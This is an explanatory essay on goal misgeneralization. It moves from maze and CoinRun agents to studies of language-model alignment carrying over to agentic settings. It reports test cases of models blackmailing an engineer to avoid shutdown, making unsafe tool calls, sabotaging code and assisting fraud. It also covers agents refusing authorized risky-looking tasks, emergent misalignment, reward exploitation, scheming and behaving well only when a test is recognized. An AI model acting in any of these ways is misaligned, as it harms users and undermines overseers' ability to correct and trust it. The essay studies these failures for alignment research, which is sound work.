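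They suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin, presumably because the agent never needed them to in order to earn its reward in training. If so, no detector built on those features could notice that the coin had moved. This explanation is plausible but not certain. In the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained without any randomized levels got a misplaced coin somewhat more often than they would have by ignoring it, so the coin may have influenced them.

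Either way, CoinRun levels, like the mazes, can be unfamiliar without separating the goals, and the reverse:

| | The coin is at the right-hand end | The coin is halfway along |
|---|---|---|
| The scenery resembles training | Both goals lead to the coin | The agent passes the coin, with no sign that anything is unusual |
| The scenery is unlike training | A detector raises an alarm, but both goals still lead to the coin | A detector raises an alarm, and the agent passes the coin |

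A detector reacts to unfamiliar scenery, but following the proxy leads the agent to the wrong place when the coin has been moved. An alarm is therefore useful only to the extent that unfamiliar scenery and moved coins occur together.

### How much evidence overturns a preference

Suppose a learner considers only two goals, the intended one and a proxy, and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Networks do not learn this way, but the idealized case shows how well the training data could distinguish the two goals. After each training example, the learner multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by the ratio of the example's probability under that goal to its probability under the proxy.

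If both goals predict the same behaviour, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A million mazes with the cheese in the corner therefore provide no evidence about whether the mouse should want the cheese or the corner. Langosco and colleagues compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer someone's goal from their behaviour and can't choose between goals that would produce the same behaviour in every situation it has observed.

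The ratio differs from 1 in a distinguishing example. If we measure the evidence as the natural logarithm of the ratio, in nats, we can add the evidence from separate examples.

1. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the intended goal, perhaps because the proxy is simpler. It needs ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to reach even odds.
2. Suppose each distinguishing example gives 0.1 nats. This would happen if the correct move had a probability of 55% under the intended goal and 50% under the proxy.
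3. The learner then needs 6.9/0.1, or about 69 distinguishing examples. After another 69, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended goal.
4. If one episode in a million is distinguishing, it takes about 69 million episodes to reach even odds.

The table shows how many episodes are needed for even odds at other shares, and for a learner with a much stronger initial bias against the intended goal.

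| Share of episodes that distinguish the goals | Starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against | Starting odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 690 | 1,380 |
| One in 100 | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| One in 1,000 | 69,000 | 138,000 |
| One in 1,000,000 | 69 million | 138 million |

For this learner, making the initial preference a thousand times stronger only doubles the number of episodes, while making distinguishing examples a thousand times rarer multiplies that number by a thousand.

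An example can also provide far more than 0.1 nats of evidence. If an expert walks away from the corner to fetch the cheese, and that move has probability 99% under the intended goal and 1% under the proxy, the move provides 4.6 nats in favor of the intended goal. Two such examples are enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 against it.

The real mouse in Cheese in the Corner did much worse than this. Even at 0.1 nats each, its roughly 15,000 mazes with moved cheese would have supplied 1,500 nats, enough to overturn almost any preference, but it still ran to the corner. One likely reason is that the mouse learned from reward instead of from an expert's moves. A mouse that runs to an empty corner and earns nothing gets no information about where the reward was. It has to reach the cheese by chance first, and that happens less often as it gets better at running to the corner.

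Longer training helps somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of one in 1,000, ordinary training misgeneralized at 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so after that. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

### Simpler solutions that fit less well

Part of the initial preference, which the calculation took as given, comes from how easily the agent can represent each goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse receives the position of the cheese as one grid of zeros and ones, and the researchers gave it the position of the dish as six identical grids. When they gave it only one dish grid, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even at low shares. Adding copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish. The copies added no information and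 did not change the reward, so the difference came entirely from what was easy to learn.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training may prefer a simple solution even if it fits the data less well than a complex one. Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same behaviour. Let ℓ be the average loss of a solution and λ a measure of its complexity, called the local learning coefficient. The lower λ is, the larger the region of parameters around the solution that work nearly as well. After n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution over the accurate one are approximately

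(λ_accurate − λ_simple) · ln n − (ℓ_simple − ℓ_accurate) · n

The first term is the advantage of simplicity, and the second is the penalty for fitting the data less well. A term proportional to n eventually exceeds one proportional to ln n, so with enough data the accurate solution becomes more probable. Until then, the simple solution is more probable, even though the training data correctly specify the accurate one.

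If 1% of examples distinguish the goals and each is worth 0.1 nats, the proxy's average loss is 0.001 nats higher than the intended goal's. By this formula, if their values of λ differ by 1, the intended goal becomes more probable after about 9,100 examples. If only one example in a million distinguishes them, it takes about 190 million. Both figures are higher than those for fixed odds of 1,000 to 1, because the advantage of simplicity grows with the number of examples.

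Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be the complex solution, because they involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that satisfies those values in most training cases could be much simpler. They add that compressing a trained model to run on a phone or robot could make the shortcut more likely, since compression usually trades accuracy for simplicity.

The formula describes the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian learner would assign after many examples, not the path of ordinary training. The paper acknowledges this and presents the formula as a proof of concept. Its evidence that the formula carries over to real networks includes an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later settled on a more complex one, as the formula predicts for growing n. But the simple solution generalized, while the complex one memorized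 the training data. Simplicity therefore favours the wrong goal only if that goal is the simpler one, and "go to the corner" is not obviously simpler than "go to the cheese".

### Proxies that nobody thought of

Designers can add distinguishing examples by hand only for proxies they have thought of. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "run to the right", but not from "get the round yellow thing". That would take levels with other round yellow things, and every further proxy needs its own examples.

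The regret-based methods avoid part of this problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not need to know the proxy, because the adversary looks for any maze where the mouse falls short. But it can search only the mazes that the generator or the alterations can produce. When the training mazes never had the cheese outside the corner, the main version of ACCEL could not teach the right goal, but a version whose alterations could put the cheese anywhere succeeded. The designer still had to let the cheese's position vary, even without identifying the corner as a proxy.

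The methods also need the reward to be correct in the situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be wrong in these unusual cases. A regret-maximizing adversary could make this problem worse. If the reward is wrong in some strange maze, a mouse that does the right thing there will appear to have high regret, and the adversary will keep choosing that maze until the mouse learns to do the wrong thing.

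The researchers are optimistic that the approach will improve with more capable systems, which should also be better adversaries, able to find or construct rare mazes with high regret. But the failure in Keys and Chests suggests a problem with estimating regret from past returns. On harder tasks, it is less likely that any agent has come close to the best possible return, so the estimate will understate the regret by more. A stronger adversary with a bad estimate of regret may do more harm than a weak one, as ACCEL did.

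Some distinguishing situations are also too dangerous to train on, and others do not exist until the system is skilled enough to create them. Shah and colleagues give an example of the second kind in a grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same behavior. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover.

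## Whether alignment training carries over to contexts it did not cover

Language models have the same problem as the mouse, because no training set can include every situation in which the intended behaviour and some proxy lead to different actions. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text (pretraining), then use a much smaller set of examples to turn it into an assistant that is helpful and refuses harmful requests. Most of the safety examples have been conversations. Companies now also use these models as agents, which call tools to read email, change records or move money, so it matters whether good behaviour learned in conversation carries over to these tasks.

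### Refusing in words and in actions

Suppose alignment training covers harmless and harmful requests in text-only chat, but only harmless requests when the model has tools. A harmful request with tools is then a new combination of familiar parts. The training cases fit the rule "refuse harmful requests", but they also fit "refuse harmful requests when answering only in text", so they don't determine whether the model will refuse when it has tools.

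Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the fourth case in five open models. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and tools with added pressure to comply. Simple programs checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data or leaving out a required approval. The table covers the first two versions. The third column shows how often a model made an unsafe tool call on harmful requests it had refused in chat, and the last column shows the same rate when the model's instructions included safety reminders.

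| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, then unsafe tool call | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Llama and Qwen refused most often in chat but differed by a factor of two once they had tools, so the chat score predicted the agent's behaviour poorly. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because it used tools for only 40% of the harmless requests and 11% of the harmful ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

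The prompts with tools also named the tools to use, and this difference in wording could explain part of the gap. However, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more violations with tools even for identical prompts that the models had refused in text. Gupta and colleagues measured behaviour, not training data, so it remains an inference that these models' training lacked harmful requests with tools.

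To look for the cause inside the models, they also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests and took the average difference as a "refusal direction". Activity along this direction was lower with tools available in four of the five models, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). Resetting the activity to its value in chat removed between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Tools therefore seem to weaken a signal that the model learned for text, but this explains only part of the failure.

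An agent can also be too cautious. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separately varies whether a task looks risky and whether the agent is authorized to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. The model would score almost perfectly on a test that counted only unsafe actions.

### A gap in Claude's safety training

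Anthropic has blamed a gap in training for failures of its own models. In 2025 it reported that, in a fictional dilemma, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. Nearly all of the safety training for that family of models consisted of chats without tools.

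Claude Sonnet 4's good safety results in chat did not fully carry over to agentic tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that Claude Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 98.2% of harmful requests made in a single message. In Kutasov and colleagues' three agentic tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the model took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

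Tools are only one of the factors that changed between these tests. In the chat tests, a user asks for something harmful. In the agentic ones nobody asks, and the model comes across a harmful option while pursuing a goal of its own. Kutasov and colleagues have evidence that both factors matter:

- They added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the chat exercises used in reinforcement learning, and left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task. The agentic tests still improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount.
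- They also trained the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These chats had no tools at all, yet they brought the rate of harmful actions down to about 1%.

Training without tools was enough in the second result, so missing tools can't be the whole explanation. The original chats seem to have given the model no practice in weighing a goal against the rules that stand in its way.

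Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether the safety training had rewarded bad behaviour by mistake, or whether the bad behaviour had spread from training in other skills. They rejected both explanations, partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about training in other skills. The success of the remedies is also weak evidence about the cause, because good training could repair damage that came from somewhere else.

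Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in the research test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This further supports the suggestion that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. Changing the name would weaken the link to the character that safety training had shaped.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four more kinds of failure in tests of frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling and coaching whistleblowers. Such failures could come from a gap in training or from faulty rewards, and it takes experiments with the training data to tell these causes apart.

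### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also carry over much further than its examples would suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. They trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code.

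A question about gender roles has little in common with a programming task, so similarity between the inputs would not have predicted this result. But the training examples and the later answers both show disregard for the person asking. A control experiment supports this reading by having the user's messages ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The same code then no longer implied a malicious assistant, and training on it did not produce broad misalignment in the original tests.

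Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the original tests were incomplete. They trained models on harmful examples mixed with or followed by harmless ones, then asked ordinary questions with and without a cue from the harmful examples. One model learned from recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish, and its cue was a mention of the sea. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer like code.

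| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | near 0% | 0.41% |
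| Insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0% | 7.1% |

The results in the first three rows are less strange than they seem, because these models were trained on bad behaviour in one context and good behaviour in another. "Misbehave around code" therefore fits their training better than either "misbehave" or "behave". The mouse that goes for the cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones follows a similar rule, but here the training data support the dependence on context. However, the misbehaviour that the cue triggers extends well beyond the insecure code in the training data.

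The fourth row is the closest to what a developer would do after discovering a problem. Training on ten thousand harmless chats nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, even with the cue. The model still misbehaved about ten times as often with the cue as without it, but both rates were very low. The repair worked better than the paper's emphasis on hidden misalignment suggests, although a developer who tested only ordinary questions would not have known about the misbehaviour that remained with the cue. The teaching result also varied between models, since GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the cue.

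Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that this greatly reduced misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but that instructions resembling the training one, including some with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. In one experiment on GPT-4.1, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time when the model had been trained on its own outputs and 22% when it had been trained on another model's.

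The same pattern has appeared in Anthropic's own training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, summarize a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for their tasks. These models became misaligned more generally, both in safety tests and in realistic agentic tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left misalignment that depended on the context. More diverse safety training was among the remedies that worked, as we would expect if the earlier safety training had covered too few contexts. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the work used closed models and gave few training details, so outsiders can't easily reproduce it.

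In their own experiments, they trained 11 small models by reinforcement learning to please simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. They then tested whether existing safety benchmarks predicted how much each model would learn to exploit those users, and most did not. Model size had no consistent effect either. Larger models exploited users less when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) and more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81). A benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did predict the results for the advice chatbot.

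Researchers have not settled why narrow training spreads. Dubiński and colleagues favour the idea that training changes the character, or persona, that the model plays, sometimes only in certain contexts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted the activity on training prompts and on test prompts in similar directions. Training may therefore affect a model's activity similarly on a question about gender roles and a programming task, even though the two texts are very different. This evidence is correlational and doesn't show which feature the two prompts share.

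### Forks, lakes and open sea

The obvious remedy is to cover more situations in training. A researcher who had spent about two decades in a laboratory that trained networks as models of the brain set out a case for this in a forum post. His main example is a network that learns to recognize forks. He pictures the training data as an island and distinguishes test cases by where they fall on the map:

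- **On the island or its shore.** The network sees a familiar fork from a new angle, or a new fork of a similar design.
- **In a lake.** The network has trained on forks with three and five tines and sees one with four. Training data surround the case, but none of them match it on a dimension that matters.
- **In a bay.** The network has trained on forks with three to five tines and sees one with two or six. Everything else about the fork is familiar.
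- **Out at sea.** The network sees a two-tined wooden fork from below, through a transparent table, against the light.

He thinks that most alignment tests resemble the training data, and that a chatbot given vastly more responsibility would face situations far outside it. He therefore proposes adding training examples of the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control and how to reason about one's own goals. The examples should also vary in irrelevant ways, as a vision researcher might vary the lighting and background in images. He expects this to add little to the training required, because a modest share of broader examples could be enough.

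One objection is that a two-dimensional map makes the lakes, which are gaps surrounded by training examples, look easier to fill than they are. With thousands of dimensions, a short step in a random direction from a lake almost always leads out to sea, beyond the region the examples surround. It is also unclear what the dimensions are for text. The proposer answers that models do represent abstract properties such as honesty, but concedes that nobody knows which ones a given training set will affect. A model might represent both "honest" and "honest when someone can check", and training for honesty could strengthen the second. More examples help only if the two properties would lead to different behavior in some of them.

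Kutasov and colleagues had tried something close to this proposal. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the agentic tests, in which the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the unethical option and compared them with a copy trained on the advice chats.

| Added training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful actions in the agentic tests |
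|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, harmful option avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats achieved the same result as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the data, although they are much less like the tests than the dilemmas in the second row are. In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. The quality of the responses mattered more than the situations covered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, even though the topics were the same.

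Training on the advice chats also improved behaviour outside these tests, as measured by an automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, while training on the test-like dilemmas barely improved the audit results. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

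### Did the broader training teach the model to spot tests?

In the discussion of the fork proposal, one reply argued that Anthropic had already tried the idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that it had made the model better at recognizing tests. This would be a serious side effect, because the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" fits the added examples as well as "behave well" does. Tests may fail to expose this proxy, because a model that follows it behaves well in situations that look like tests.

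Kutasov and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and the model does recognize tests. According to Fortune (2025), it said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the system card as saying that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test, and reports that misbehaviour sometimes increased when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition.

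It is much less certain that training on these dilemmas causes models to recognise tests. Strange scenarios could make any capable model suspicious, whatever its training. Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on the dilemmas. Yet Anthropic reported a month later that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Unless Anthropic trained Sonnet 5 on the dilemmas too, something else must also increase recognition of tests. In the same report, Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

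A commenter in the thread proposed checking whether models in real use sometimes mistake a genuine but unusual request for a test, as they should if unfamiliar situations make them suspect one. Such mistakes might even be harmless, since a model that suspects a test would behave well, and the dangerous case is a model that can reliably tell tests from real use.

### Changing what the examples mean

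The advice chats worked partly because they explained the behaviour they demonstrated. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of explanation in a small experiment. The researchers first trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained a set of preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences.

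After the same fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The chats were consistent with either value, just as mazes with the cheese always in the corner are consistent with a mouse seeking either the cheese or the corner. The documents determined which value each copy learned, without any need for examples in which the affordable option and the American option differed.

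Li and colleagues then applied the method to an agentic test much like the blackmail one, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI should not put its own preservation first, then fine-tuned them on ordinary single-turn chats without tools. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on chats that included written reasoning lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, though, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero without the documents, so at least part of their benefit is that they reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

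This is good evidence that chat training can carry over to agents. But the documents discuss self-preservation, the temptation in the test, so the test's theme was familiar to the model even though its format was new. Explanations also improved how the models applied rules. When trained on a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and adding reasons for the rules lowered it to 2%.

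The approach can also start earlier, in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only what the text contained about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then measured how often each model chose the misaligned action in scenarios with two options. They had written synthetic documents for the scenarios based on articles but not for those based on textbooks.

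| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AI in such situations never learns what the considerations are. The advantage lasted through later training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining kept most of the benefit, and average scores on ability tests fell by two to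 four points.

The textbook scenarios cover new topics, but they share the two-option format and the concerns of the other scenarios, so they are still close to the training data. The models were also too weak to act as agents, and the method did not protect them against emergent misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence of carryover in agents. After they trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate in the agentic test fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

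A discussion of the pretraining work raised a deeper objection. Suppose a model could learn to play either an aligned AI or one that behaves well only until it is sure nobody is testing it. Stories about well-behaved AIs fit both characters, so training on more of these stories doesn't change the relative odds of the two, as with the mouse's two goals.

One participant answered that the stories can be made to differ. In fiction, a hidden threat usually comes out before the end, so a long story in which it never does is mild evidence that it isn't there. Developers could also add accounts set years after an AI's release, in which it has had many real opportunities to betray people and taken none. Most of these accounts would still fit an AI that was patiently pretending, so each would shift the odds only a little, and he accepted that the process would need a great deal of text.

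## High-stakes situations that cannot be rehearsed

Developers can't safely test whether an AI would betray people by giving it a real chance to do so, because if it took the chance, they might not get another try. They can, however, write stories about an AI that has many such chances and takes none of them. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats the lack of a safe test as the central difficulty in controlling what an advanced AI wants. It calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go rogue successfully, for example by escaping its developers' control or seizing power. On all other inputs, developers can let the AI fail, correct it and test it again.

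He calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A model has to behave well on dangerous inputs after being trained and tested only on safe ones, and if it doesn't, developers may be unable to learn from the failure.

### Sorting inputs by consequence

This division doesn't match any of the five notions of novelty. Suppose an agent twice receives the same instruction to transfer money, once while connected to a simulated bank and once to a real one. The two inputs are the same text, so they have the same position relative to the convex hull and the same features inside the network, but only the second has consequences. Conversely, a string of random characters sent to a chatbot may be far from anything in training but is unlikely to cause harm.

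Developers also lose safe tests as their systems become more capable. Carlsmith points out that an AI skilled enough at manipulation could be dangerous to talk to, and one skilled enough at hacking could be dangerous to run on computers with ordinary security. A conversation that was a safe test for one model may therefore be a dangerous input for its successor.

Dangerous inputs don't have to look unusual. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that people may have time to check only a random sample of an AI's work. A rogue option might then exist only in the unchecked episodes, and if the AI can't tell which those are, they come from the same distribution as the checked ones. This is the best case for the developers, but average performance is still a poor guide when single failures matter. If the AI goes rogue in one episode out of 100,000, people should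 expect ten failures in a million unchecked episodes.

Carlsmith doesn't think the lack of rehearsal is fatal by itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. The AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one. A successful first leap from safe to dangerous inputs is some evidence that the method works, though each later leap to a new kind of dangerous input is again a first attempt.

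Several things make the leap harder with an AI than with a friend. Developers may misjudge its behaviour even on safe inputs, and so reward a lie they failed to notice. They can't get some of the data they would like, such as its behaviour on many tasks that each take months, or in a world where someone has cured cancer. They understand little of its internal reasoning, and it may be trying to mislead them. Carlsmith divides the work into four steps:

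1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't behaving well there only to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to others, until it is possible to predict with confidence what it will do on the dangerous ones it will meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour.

He expects the fourth step to be comparatively easy, because sabotage and escape plainly violate most reasonable instructions. The second step seems hardest to him, because a "schemer", an AI that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, tries to act in tests exactly as a safe AI would.

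### Reasons to expect the leap to fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but worries that they will have to rely on immature methods on the "first critical try". Researchers used sigmoid neurons for decades before they adopted the simpler ReLU, and he expects the first critical attempt at alignment to depend on the equivalent of sigmoids. He also argues that anything like current training would have to carry good behaviour across a large shift, from safe training conditions to ones where the system could kill everybody.

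Yudkowsky also argues that training can correct a system's false beliefs, because they make its predictions fail, but can't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour throughout training. For example, every wall the mouse bumps into corrects its picture of the maze, but nothing in an ordinary training maze corrects its preference for the corner. He concludes that once a system's abilities start to extend far beyond training, they will extend further than its alignment.

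Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that systems will at some point work very well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment will predictably fail to extend to them. Both compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and in the ancestral environment hunger and sexual desire helped people do so. Humans later became able to land on the moon, but they didn't start to pursue descendants for their own sake, and they invented contraception.

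Steven Byrnes, who reviews the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks evolution differs too much from AI training for this comparison to settle much. He replaces it with a story about a designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She makes them like sweet food and dislike pain, tests them in Africa until they behave as she wants, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. People still have the drives that worked in her test environment, but they have created options she never considered.

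Byrnes describes human progress as a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Each round changes which actions are available, so a system that ran the cycle independently would keep moving itself out of its training distribution. The agent that learned to chop down every tree did this on a small scale, because its own growing skill created the situation in which its goal went wrong.

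Byrnes acknowledges that the story leaves out supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch a system as it works and correct it. Byrnes is still mostly pessimistic. An AI that runs a company has to keep working out new things in new areas, so tests before its release can't cover what it will later think of, and he doubts that people will keep up with it.

### Reasons to expect it to succeed

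A common argument for pessimism is that many goals would lead a capable AI to behave well in training so that it could pursue them later, while its developers would accept relatively few goals. If training picks among all the goals that fit good behavior in training, it will probably pick a bad one.

Two critics reply that this argument would also prove that neural networks never generalize. They give the example of a network learning to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of these functions give wrong answers on the other pairs. Yet networks do learn to answer new problems, and larger networks, which can represent more of the wrong functions, usually do better. Training can also produce wrong functions.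 When researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new data, the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly and did no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training avoids such networks, so counting the possible solutions doesn't show which one it will find.

This defeats the argument from counting alone. But the addition problems in the test were of the same kind as those in training, and the dispute is about what happens when two goals that fit training call for different behaviour. In the maze experiments, training clearly favoured one such goal over the other, and often it was the wrong one. The critics conclude that the chance of AIs spontaneously becoming schemers is perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that training favours the intended goal, and their positive evidence is indirect. For instance,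 they note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

Other optimists reverse Yudkowsky's claim and hold that alignment generalizes further than abilities. Byrnes attributes this view to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could likewise apply them to actions it can't yet carry out.

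Byrnes says the main question is whether the AI is robustly motivated by those preferences or will lose that motivation when it has new options. An AI can understand a preference without acting on it, and the evidence on how far good conduct carries over from chat to agentic tasks is mixed. The advice chats improved Claude's conduct as an agent, but several open models behaved worse once they had tools.

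Carlsmith offers a more modest reason for hope in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AIs a tangle of strange motives that will be disastrous in powerful systems. He compares choosing a picture that contains a cat with choosing an action that fits a sensible reading of some instructions. Image classifiers don't recognize cats as people do, and adversarial images can fool them, but they are reliable enough for many uses, including on pictures unlike their training data. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why choosing actions should be different in kind, if the AI isn't misleading anyone and its training signal was accurate.

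His example of a strange motive is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in training but diverges from it in some odd cases. The divergence matters only if one of those cases comes up and the AI does something catastrophic rather than merely peculiar. He thinks small errors are much more dangerous in an AI that tries to bring about the best possible future, because it would push its slightly wrong idea of the good to an extreme. A rule against certain actions works more like a filter, because the AI has to recognize that an action is forbidden rather than find the most honest action conceivable.

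The comparison with classifiers has two weaknesses, both of which Carlsmith raises. The first is that an AI must be more reliable on dangerous inputs than a classifier usually needs to be. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent for recognizing cats, but an AI that relied on such a filter through 1,000 independent dangerous inputs would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Carlsmith answers that if only a few copies of an AI go rogue on strange inputs, people could use the others to contain them, which helps as long as no single failure is decisive.

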